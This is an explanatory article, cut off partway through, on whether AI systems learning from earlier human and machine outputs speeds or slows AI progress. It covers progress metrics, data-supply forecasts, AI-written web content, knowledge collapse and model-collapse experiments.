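# Whether learning from earlier human and machine outputs speeds or slows AI progress

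## What it means for AI to learn from earlier outputs, and how its pace is measured

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make each new system largely from existing material: text and program code that people wrote, answers that older AI systems generated, software tools, and the results of earlier research. The term *earlier outputs* covers all of this material, whether people or machines made it. Nobody seriously disputes that it is useful, since a laboratory that had to begin without the web's text and existing software libraries would make little progress. But researchers disagree about how it affects the pace of progress. Some expect the field to advance at an ever higher rate as AI systems help to build their successors. Others expect errors in machine-made material, or the growing difficulty of research, to slow it down. Stating this disagreement precisely requires some machine-learning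 vocabulary and a clear definition of "faster".

### What a language model is

Most of the systems at issue are *large language models*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. It generates text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes scores for the possible next tokens from the prompt and the tokens so far, a selection rule picks one, and the program appends it and runs the model again (Sunehag 2026, *From Grind to Grasp*). The resulting text is the model's *output*, which may be an essay, a proof, a computer program, or a command that a surrounding program carries out.

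The weights start as random numbers, and *training* adjusts them. In *pretraining*, the long first phase, the developer runs the model over huge collections of books, web pages and source code and has it predict each next token. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. For each token, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, one tenth gives about 2.30, and full confidence in the correct token gives zero. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss.

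A model with a low loss is good at continuing text, but not necessarily useful. Developers therefore go on to *post-training*, which is everything they do to a model after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 30 people, includes in this both refining a model for specific tasks and letting it use more computing power while it generates an answer. Only refinement changes the weights, so its effects carry over to later tasks automatically. Extra computing power helps only with the answer being generated, unless somebody saves that answer or trains a model on it.

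### How earlier outputs reach a new system

An earlier output can reach a model as *training data*. A developer trains the model on text, code or recorded decisions, and what it learns from them is stored in its weights. Sunehag gives an example from chess. A conventional chess engine chooses a move by searching through many possible continuations, which takes a lot of computation. Researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, on the values that an engine's search had assigned to moves. The resulting network plays strongly without searching when it selects a move, because its weights hold what it learned from the engine's earlier searches. How much a model gains from training data varies. It may only reproduce memorised passages or recall test answers that were in its training text, or it may acquire a method that saves work across many tasks.

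Earlier outputs also serve as *working material*, meaning the code, tools and notes that a system uses during a task without changing its weights. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, has a function that solves systems of linear equations using routines from another library, LAPACK. A person or coding model that calls this function doesn't have to write the procedure again, though the computer still has to do the arithmetic. An AI *agent* is a language model that can act through a surrounding program, for instance by running commands. It can add to the working material by saving a note or a test for later tasks. Sunehag points out that finding and reading notes in a large archive also takes work.

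Earlier outputs also contribute through *research*, when they help people or machines design the new system and run the experiments behind it. According to Sunehag, today's *frontier* models (the most capable that exist at a given time) can already speed up the development of their successors by helping people produce code and prepare training tasks faster. The successor can gain a better design, or the same design sooner, even if nothing from the older model remains in its weights or files.

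A single software library written by an AI system could take all of these paths, since it might be part of the next model's pretraining text, serve as a tool for that model, and run inside the laboratory's experiments. The paths are still worth distinguishing because errors are easier to correct on some than on others. Deleting a broken tool or a bad note is much easier than removing the effects of false text that has already shaped the weights. The distinction also matters for claims about what a model "knows". Sunehag observes that people sometimes mean the trained weights alone and sometimes the whole workflow of prompts, tools and checks around them, and the answer can depend on which they mean.

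### Level, speed and acceleration

Suppose a developer needs 81 units of computation to train a model to a fixed standard this year, 27 next year, 9 the year after, and 3 the year after that. Efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed, triples every year, so if it starts at 1, it rises to 3, 9 and then 27. The *level* is efficiency at a given date. The *speed* is the factor by which efficiency grows in a year, which here is always 3. *Acceleration* is a rise in that factor. This example shows no acceleration, even though the yearly gains of 2, 6 and 18 keep getting larger. Growth by a constant factor is exponential, and it counts as steady progress in this sense.

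Other courses can start with the same tripling and end up far apart:

| Course of progress | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (exponential) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Accelerating | 1 | 3 | 12 | 60 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Slowing | 1 | 3 | 7.5 | 15 | 3, 2.5, 2 |
| One-off speed-up | 1 | 3 | 18 | 108 | 3, 6, 6 |

The one-off speed-up is easy to mistake for acceleration. It has the highest level in year 3, but its factor rises once and then stays constant. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats an initial speed-up separately from acceleration. The distinction matters because new tools might double the pace of research once and do nothing further to it. Anyone who measures across the change will see the factor rise, but will need several more years of data to find out whether it keeps rising.

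A feedback loop, in which a system's outputs return to it as inputs, does not guarantee acceleration either. Forethought illustrates this with a system in which 200 units of input produce 20 units of output. A tenth of the output, 2 units, goes back in, so the inputs grow by 1 percent. Later, 400 units of input produce 40 units of output, 4 units go back in, and growth is still 1 percent. If 400 units of input had produced 80 units of output, and 800 had produced 320, the growth rate would have risen from 1 percent to 2 and then to 4. Growth accelerates only if output more than doubles when input doubles.

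*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as a growth rate that rises with the level already reached while outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. A field that grows faster because companies hire more people and buy more chips does not meet this definition, since its own outputs are not causing the acceleration.

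### How researchers measure capability and efficiency

No instrument reads off the capability of an AI system directly, and the usual substitutes differ in what they count.

The *capability index*, in full the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, is the work of the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from 41 *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one number per model. A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of history, because a test that one generation of models fails completely may be trivial for a later one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out how to join many tests into a longer scale. They assume that the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* follows the formula

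score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α*b* × (C*m* − D*b*))

Here C*m* is the model's capability, D*b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α*b* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer can search for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Those values make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common.

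Only differences between index scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI chose the scale for convenience, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The index's weakness is that it reduces every skill to one number, so two models with the same score may be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their capability scores predicted, while several did worse than predicted on one that involves images.

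The *time horizon* measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps the measurements up to date and describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For the remaining tasks, it uses expert estimates or times from quality testing. METR then runs the AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

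A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The measure's biggest limitation is that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when researchers applied the same method to tasks in which an AI system must operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a time horizon means very little unless the kind of task is named.

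Cunningham and colleagues define *algorithmic efficiency*, the quantity in the tripling example, as the inverse of the training *compute* (the amount of computation spent on training) that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. One way to measure it is to find how much compute today's methods need to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. But the result depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that better algorithms bring much smaller gains in small runs than in large ones. At a small enough scale, algorithms could have improved more slowly than hardware, although the usual view is that they have improved much faster.

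The scales of these measures also affect how acceleration looks on a chart. In the model that Ho and colleagues fit, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Tripling efficiency raises capability as much as tripling compute does, and each tripling adds the same amount. If compute is unchanged and efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate, the index therefore rises in a straight line. During acceleration, the index would gain more points each year, and efficiency would grow by a larger factor each year. The time horizon behaves like efficiency, in that a fixed gain on the index multiplies it by a roughly constant factor. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

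### What the dispute is about

Arguments about AI that builds on earlier outputs often slide between three questions:

1. Does inherited work help? It does if a new system, or the people who build it, achieve more with it than they would without it.
2. Does it make the next improvement easier? Here the comparison is between successive improvements of similar size, and the test is whether the later one takes less work. Sunehag speaks of *recursive gain* when a system helps to build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size costs less work, or which gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources.
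3. Does progress in calendar time speed up? This depends on how much work an improvement needs and also on how much work people and machines can get through in a month.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. In an example from Sunehag, a machine finds a proof by enormous search. The proof may settle a problem without giving mathematicians a reusable method for related problems, so the result is useful but the next proof is no easier.

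Research can speed up even when each improvement takes more work. Imagine a laboratory that can do 100 hours of work a day and needs 1,000 hours for an improvement. It finishes in 10 days. The next comparable improvement needs 2,000 hours, but by then the laboratory has enough people and machines to do 400 hours a day, so it finishes in 5. If the next improvement instead needed only 800 hours but the laboratory had shrunk to 50 hours a day, the easier step would take 16 days. Sunehag notes that total machine computation per improvement can rise while human effort per improvement falls, and that this speeds up progress when human effort is the limiting factor.

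The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known case for compounding feedback in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which he wrote in 1965. In the passage that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He reasons that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

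The opposite expectation is that progress will slow, because earlier outputs become worse training data or further advances become harder to make. Models trained generation after generation on the outputs of earlier models can lose accuracy and variety, an effect called *model collapse*, so a growing share of machine-made text might degrade what later models learn. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even with good data, Good's explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck.

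## Human writing and code: how models inherit it, and how the supply is changing

Most of what a language model learns in pretraining comes from text that people wrote for each other. Progress might slow if that text runs short, or speed up if people produce useful new material faster than before. Both possibilities depend on how a model learns from human text.

### From predicting text to knowing things

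Given the words "The chemical symbol for tungsten is", a model early in training may assign "W" a probability of 2 percent, which means a loss of 3.91 on that token. The training program then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have made "W" more probable, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. One step changes very little, but the same fact also appears in different words in periodic tables, exam papers, welding manuals and articles about light bulbs. If the model assigns "W" a probability of 60 percent after many such steps, the loss on that token is down to 0.51.

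A model could also lower its loss by memorising each document separately, and models do memorise some passages, especially frequent ones. But the weights have room for only a small part of the training text. An adjustment that links tungsten with "W" helps on every document that mentions the symbol, so adjustments like this add up over training, while those that help with only one document tend to be lost. Models learn skills the same way. A model can better predict the last line of a worked sum if it can do the sum, and how a programmer finishes a function if it keeps track of what each variable contains. Code is unusually good for learning skills because programmers often put a description of what a program should do right next to the instructions that do it.

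A model trained on human text has the strengths and gaps of the written record. It learns popular errors as well as popular truths, because both are equally predictable. People seldom write down how a welder judges a joint by eye, or the dozen attempts that failed before a proof worked, so the model learns little about either.

### What more text buys

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the classic account of how much a model gains from more text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often known as the Chinchilla paper after a model they trained. They fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred models of different sizes:

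loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The constants A and B set how large these added losses are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

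Suppose b is 0.3 and the data term is 0.200 at one trillion tokens. These are illustrative round numbers, roughly the size that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Each doubling of the data then multiplies the term by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81.

| Training tokens | Data term B/D^b | Fall in loss from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.200 | |
| 2 trillion | 0.162 | 0.038 |
| 4 trillion | 0.132 | 0.030 |
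| 8 trillion | 0.107 | 0.025 |
| 16 trillion | 0.087 | 0.020 |

The first doubling takes one trillion new tokens and raises the typical probability of the correct token by almost 4 percent, while the last takes eight trillion and raises it by 2 percent. So even if the supply of text grew exponentially, the yearly falls in loss would get smaller. The later gains may still be useful, because loss is an average over all tokens, most of them easy, and a fall of 0.02 could hide a large improvement on the few tokens that determine whether a proof or program works.

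The same research also gives a rule for how much text a developer needs. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given amount of compute produces the best model with about 20 tokens per weight. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With N = D/20, that is 6D²/20, so the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute. According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by 3 percent. Fourfold growth in compute doubles the demand for text each year.

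### How much human text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The figures here are from the thoroughly revised version of June 2024. The paper uses the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the searchable web. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Accounting for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95 percent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion. The paper estimates 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including the parts that search engines cannot reach.

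A developer cannot use all of this. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI judge that only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on without noticeably hurting the model. But a developer can train on the same text more than once, and the researchers allow for repetition to increase the supply up to fivefold. With both corrections, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

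They then projected demand. Training sets for notable language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest published ones held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would pass 300 trillion in a little under three and a half years. Their full model, which also accounts for growth in the stock and limits on compute, gives 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use up the stock, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train small models on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. If frontier developers did this with five times as many tokens per weight, the date would come a year sooner.

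Sources outside the searchable web would not much delay the date when human text for training runs out. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Adding all of this text would delay the date by about a year and a half, but using it would gravely violate users' privacy, and several competing companies control it. Hiring people to write is even less promising. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for wages in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

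### Reading the same text again

Researchers only partly know how far repetition can stretch the stock. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for several *epochs*, or passes over the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that they found up to four epochs nearly as good as fresh data, and that the benefit of further passes then fell quickly. Villalobos and colleagues based their fivefold allowance on this work, which estimated that repetition could at most be worth 3 to 15 times the original data.

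Kim and colleagues found that repeating training data can make a model worse. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and assumed unlimited compute. With ordinary training methods, more passes lowered the loss on unseen text at first and then raised it, because the model began to fit accidental details of its training set. They point out that Muennighoff's formula cannot predict this rise, since the loss it predicts can only fall with more passes, and that before fitting it, his group removed most of the runs in which the loss rose.

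The harm was largely avoidable. Kim and colleagues used up to 30 times the usual *weight decay*, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero and discourages memorising. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with these methods combined, training on 200 million tokens would match the performance of the standard method on 5.17 times as much text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added training on copies of the text with random words blanked out, and estimated that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

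Xu and colleagues also found a fault in the 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Because the formula adds its terms, it implies that a shortage of text raises prediction error by the same amount in small and large models. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the increase was greater in larger models. The formula therefore understates the problem as developers head into a situation where models keep growing but the supply of text does not.

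Both groups used far less text than commercial developers do. Xu and colleagues used 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. Kim and colleagues ran their main experiments on 200 million, checked the results with larger amounts, and used 4 billion in a separate test on mathematical web text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Kim's group expects its gains to persist with more data but has not tested them near that scale. Even if the gains carry over in full, they are one-off. With training sets growing 2.4-fold each year, a method that makes text go 5.17 times as far covers a little under two years of growth, after which developers need another method.

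### What has become of the forecast

The forecast range began in 2026, and it is hard to say whether the predicted shortage has begun. In May 2026, Epoch AI's website still carried the June 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 repeated the range of 2026 to 2032 and reported leading researchers' worry about "peak data", according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said the world has already reached that peak, and Elon Musk has claimed that AI developers have exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects this description and notes that developers built almost all of their models from the public web, only one of the places where people keep data.

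Direct evidence would have to come from the size of the newest training sets, which the leading companies mostly keep secret. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their trend for this reason. They expected developers to turn to other material before the text ran out, and thought better methods and model-made training data would probably let progress continue past that limit. In growth models, text matters as one of several scarce inputs. The size of the shortage also depends on what people continue to produce, which AI has begun to change.

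### What AI use does to the public web

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, measured one part of the change for the Pew Research Center. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026, for a total of 490,000 pages. They ran the text through Open Pangram, which scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). They counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as showing meaningful signs of AI writing or editing.

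By this test, 10 percent of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot showed such signs. But the snapshot includes many pages from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chatbots are very unlikely to have written those. Among pages with a publication date after the release, the share was 35 percent. In samples from 2026, it was about 10 percent for .com addresses, 4.6 percent for .org, and about 1 percent for .edu and .gov.

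These last figures are close to the detector's error rate. Pew Research Center reports that the detector also flagged about 1 percent of pages from 2021 and 2022, almost certainly by mistake, so universities and government bodies may publish a little AI text or almost none. As a check, the researchers ran 62,370 pages through a more accurate commercial detector, and the two programs agreed on 96 percent of them. Much of that agreement is to be expected, because most pages are written by humans and any two reasonable detectors will agree about those. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. The trend is therefore much more reliable than the classification of any single page. The 35 percent figure is based on only the 10 to 15 percent of pages that carry a date, and these may not be typical. But Dolezal and colleagues (2026) also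 found 35 percent for newly published websites, using the Internet Archive and another method.

The older text is still available to developers and has not become worse. Machine-written pages dilute the newer text, which models need to learn about anything that happened after 2022, and training on those pages without filtering them may lead to errors. But Pew measured shares of pages, so its study doesn't show whether people write less than they used to or whether machine-written pages were added to an unchanged amount of human writing.

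People clearly wrote less on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions and a longstanding source of explanations of code for models. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less helpful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to these sites. Users' ratings of posts did not change significantly, and experienced contributors cut back about as much as beginners, which suggests that the site lost more than trivial and duplicate questions.

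Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* cites Reuters Institute figures showing that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 websites fell by 33 percent worldwide and 38 percent in the United States between November 2024 and November 2025. A publisher pays for reporting or product tests and earns the money back from visitors. If an AI system passes on the findings without sending anyone to the site, the publisher has less reason to pay for more of this work. The traffic figures don't measure how much original work publishers have given up so far.

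### Could shared knowledge itself shrink?

Two formal models extend this worry to a world where people rely on AI for most of what they learn. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson models a community whose members can learn either from the full range of existing knowledge, at full price, or from a cheaper AI system that covers only the middle of the range and leaves out unusual views and rare facts. The community's beliefs depend on what its members have recently sampled. With the default settings, a 20 percent discount on the AI route leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does. People in the model can notice that rare knowledge is valuable and go back to paying for it, so collapse happens only under some conditions, such as when the discount is large or people are slow to learn what they are missing.

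*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a similar danger that arises from incentives. In its model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to general knowledge, as a programmer does by solving a problem at work and posting the solution. When an AI system gives good advice about each person's situation, that effort becomes less worthwhile, so people add less to general knowledge. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes. Better ways to pool what people still learn make this outcome less likely.

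The decline of Stack Overflow looks very much like the first steps of this mechanism. The model assumes that only human effort adds to general knowledge. Its conclusion would be weaker if AI systems could also add to it, for example by running experiments or proving theorems. Peterson's result depends just as heavily on the assumption that AI answers come from the middle of the range.

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen have tested something close to that second assumption. They asked 27 language models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, in 200 different wordings, and compared the range of information in the answers with what a Google search returned. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Почему ИИ дает одинаковые ответы* ("Why AI gives the same answers"), reports that GPT-5's answers were 18.5 percent less diverse than the search results, and that chatbots' answers in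 general were nearly 19 percent less diverse. Newer models gave somewhat more diverse answers than their predecessors, whereas a steady collapse would have made them less diverse. The narrowing that Peterson assumes is real but moderate, and for now it seems to be easing. The study did not examine whether people who read the answers went on to know or write less.

### The new supply: code

While public question-and-answer writing has declined, people and machines are producing far more code. GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, recorded 7.38 billion *commits* (saved sets of changes to a project) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year before, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* puts the rise at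 sixfold and reports 1.4 billion commits in April and 2.9 billion in August.

Commit counts can be meaningfully compared only within one series, because published totals differ widely. For 2025, GitHub's *Octoverse* of that year gave nearly 1 billion commits, WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026) gave close to 5 billion, and the later *Octoverse* gave 12.9 billion. According to Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*, the later *Octoverse* reports 34.3 billion commits for the twelve months to the end of September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before and 10.0 billion the year before that. The monthly and yearly figures probably do not count the same things either, since about 1.5 billion commits a month up to April and 2.9 billion a month from May to August would imply only about 30 billion for the year. Within the yearly series, the longest recent one, growth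 accelerated from 29 percent in 2025 to 166 percent in 2026, meaning that the yearly growth factor itself rose.

The rise may not reflect an acceleration in useful human work. GitHub attributes it to AI agents, which started 17 percent of *pull requests* (proposals to add changes to a project) in March 2026 and more than 40 percent by September. Citing the same *Octoverse*, the Japanese technology site @IT reports in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* that about 55 percent of all commits since June went to new projects. Many of those projects may never find a user. But @IT also reports that in September developers accepted 90 percent of the agents' proposals within two weeks, compared with about 86 percent of the rest. In February, the agents' acceptance rate had been slightly lower than that of the rest.

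Acceptance is a weak test, since the person who approves a change is often the one who asked an agent to make it. Still, somebody wanted the change, and often tested or corrected it. Sunehag notes that this direction, testing and review help determine which code survives, and that developers of general-purpose frontier models include selected repository code in their pretraining data. Much of the human contribution to software has thus shifted from writing code to asking for it and deciding what to keep. This takes far less time per line, so the volume of code can grow much faster than the number of programmers.

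### Who holds the new human work

Much of this new material is not public. Private projects accounted for 81.5 percent of contributions on GitHub in the year to August 2025, according to @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」*. Contributions to public projects have since grown from 1.12 billion to 2.5 billion, but outsiders can't see most of what programmers do, and they can see even less of other kinds of human work.

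AI companies now pay experts to make training material that never appears on the web. A growing part of it consists of *reinforcement-learning environments*, each of which includes a task, tools for attempting it, and a procedure that scores the attempt. For example, an accountant might prepare a company's books with a hidden mistake and write a program that checks whether a model has found it. Sunehag reports that nearly half of the new model-training projects at Scale AI, which supplies training data, involved such environments in February 2026. This work can capture what the written record leaves out, such as how a professional does a task and what counts as doing it well.

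People's conversations with chatbots are the other large private source. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 24 percent use them every day, Bestvater and colleagues report. A programmer who would once have posted a question on Stack Overflow now asks a chatbot, pastes in the error message, tries the suggested fix and says whether it worked. The exchange contains much the same information as the old public thread, and perhaps more, since the chatbot company also learns which suggestions failed. Only that company can train on the exchange, and only where its terms allow.

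So useful new human work is mainly moving into private hands. The public supply of code is still growing, but the human share of new web pages has clearly fallen. There is no good evidence that people contribute less overall than before, and paid experts and users now contribute things that no web page ever contained. But all of this takes human time, which makes it harder to sustain the pace of progress. The demand for text has doubled every year, and the number of experts a company can hire and the hours its users spend will not do so for long. An expert's task does have one advantage over a page of text, because a model can attempt it thousands of times and learn from different mistakes.

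## Training on unfiltered model output: when errors build up

The cheapest way to get more training text is to generate it with a model. Researchers call this text *synthetic data*. Developers also collect it by accident when they gather text from the web, where machine-written pages are now common. If nobody checks the text before the next model trains on it, that model also learns the mistakes in it.

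In its pure form, this kind of training is a loop. A developer trains a first model on *real data*, which for text means text that people wrote. That model generates a new dataset of the same size, and the developer trains a second model on it. The second model generates the data for a third, and so on. Each round is one *generation*. Later models learn about the world only through earlier ones, so they can't recover anything an earlier generation lost.

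### Why rare cases vanish first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes the damage to three sources of error. The main one is that every dataset is a finite sample, which leaves some things out by chance. The second is that the model may be unable to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate humps will be wrong however much data there is. The third is that training may not find the best weights for the model. A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help, because it can also copy the random noise in its training data more closely.

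The sampling error affects rare cases most. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and the first model has learned this share exactly. If it generates 1,000 sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. For a topic that comes up in one sentence in 100, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. If the disease is missing, a second model that copies the frequencies in its training data will give it a probability of zero, and no later model will mention it. A rare topic's share can also rise by luck, but later models can lose that gain. Shumailov and colleagues show that a loop of such models must end with a single outcome repeated forever. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data.

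Real language models are less extreme, since they give every token at least a tiny probability. But developers often generate text with settings that favour likely tokens. The best known is the *temperature*. At a low temperature, the program picks the most likely tokens more often than the model's probabilities alone would produce. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that low temperatures and short lists of candidate tokens remove rare material from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set.

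### The Gaussian case

The loop is easiest to calculate for a bell curve, or *Gaussian distribution*, which has only two adjustable numbers. These are the mean and the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the real data have a variance of 1. In each generation, a program draws *n* points from the current curve and fits a new curve by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those points most probable. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean. This tends to be slightly too small, because the points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. On average it is 1 − 1/*n* times the variance of the curve that produced the points, so after *t* generations

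expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With 100 points per generation, 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of the variance is left after 100 generations.

This narrowing changes the middle of the curve only moderately but removes almost all of the tails. If the mean stays in place, the share of points within one original standard deviation of it rises from 68 to 90 percent. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

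A typical run loses more variance than the average suggests. The median run has only about 13 percent of its variance left, but a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. Shumailov and colleagues' theorem covers a slightly different fit that corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1 forever. The variance still shrinks to zero in practically every run, because its random changes multiply. For example, a rise of 50 percent followed by a fall of 50 percent leaves 75 percent of the original. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by its probability within a single training history rather than by the average error over many.

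Larger samples slow this down. With a million points per generation, the expected variance takes a million generations to fall to 37 percent of its starting value.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop with a language model, and their results, published in *Nature* in July 2024, made the term *model collapse* widely known. They used OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million weights. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and continued to the ninth generation, repeating the whole experiment five times.

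They measured the damage by *perplexity* on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, and a value of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M's perplexity was 115 before training on the real articles in wikitext2 and 34 afterward. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54 to 62. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data and made ten passes over its training set instead of five, and performance fell only slightly.

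Most of the generated text became more typical, meaning that the first model would have assigned it a higher probability. But a small part became so odd that the first model would never have produced it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The loop harmed the models in these experiments but did not make them useless. Even the damaged models had about half the perplexity of the model that had never trained on Wikipedia. The researchers generated the text by *beam search*, which looks for the most probable continuation and so probably removed rare material faster than ordinary random sampling would have. They ruled out the models' habit of repeating phrases as the only cause of the harm. When they penalised repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment.

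### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the main version of the experiment, each generation's data replaced all earlier data. This is called *replacement*, and developers have no reason to do it, since the older text is still available. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared it with *accumulation*, which adds each generation's synthetic data to the original data and all earlier synthetic data.

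They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression. There are *T* examples, each with *d* input numbers and a label. The true label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². A program estimates the weights from the examples, uses them to calculate new labels for the same inputs, adds fresh noise of the same size, and estimates the weights again. The average squared error of the first estimate is

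first-generation error = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, this is 0.1.

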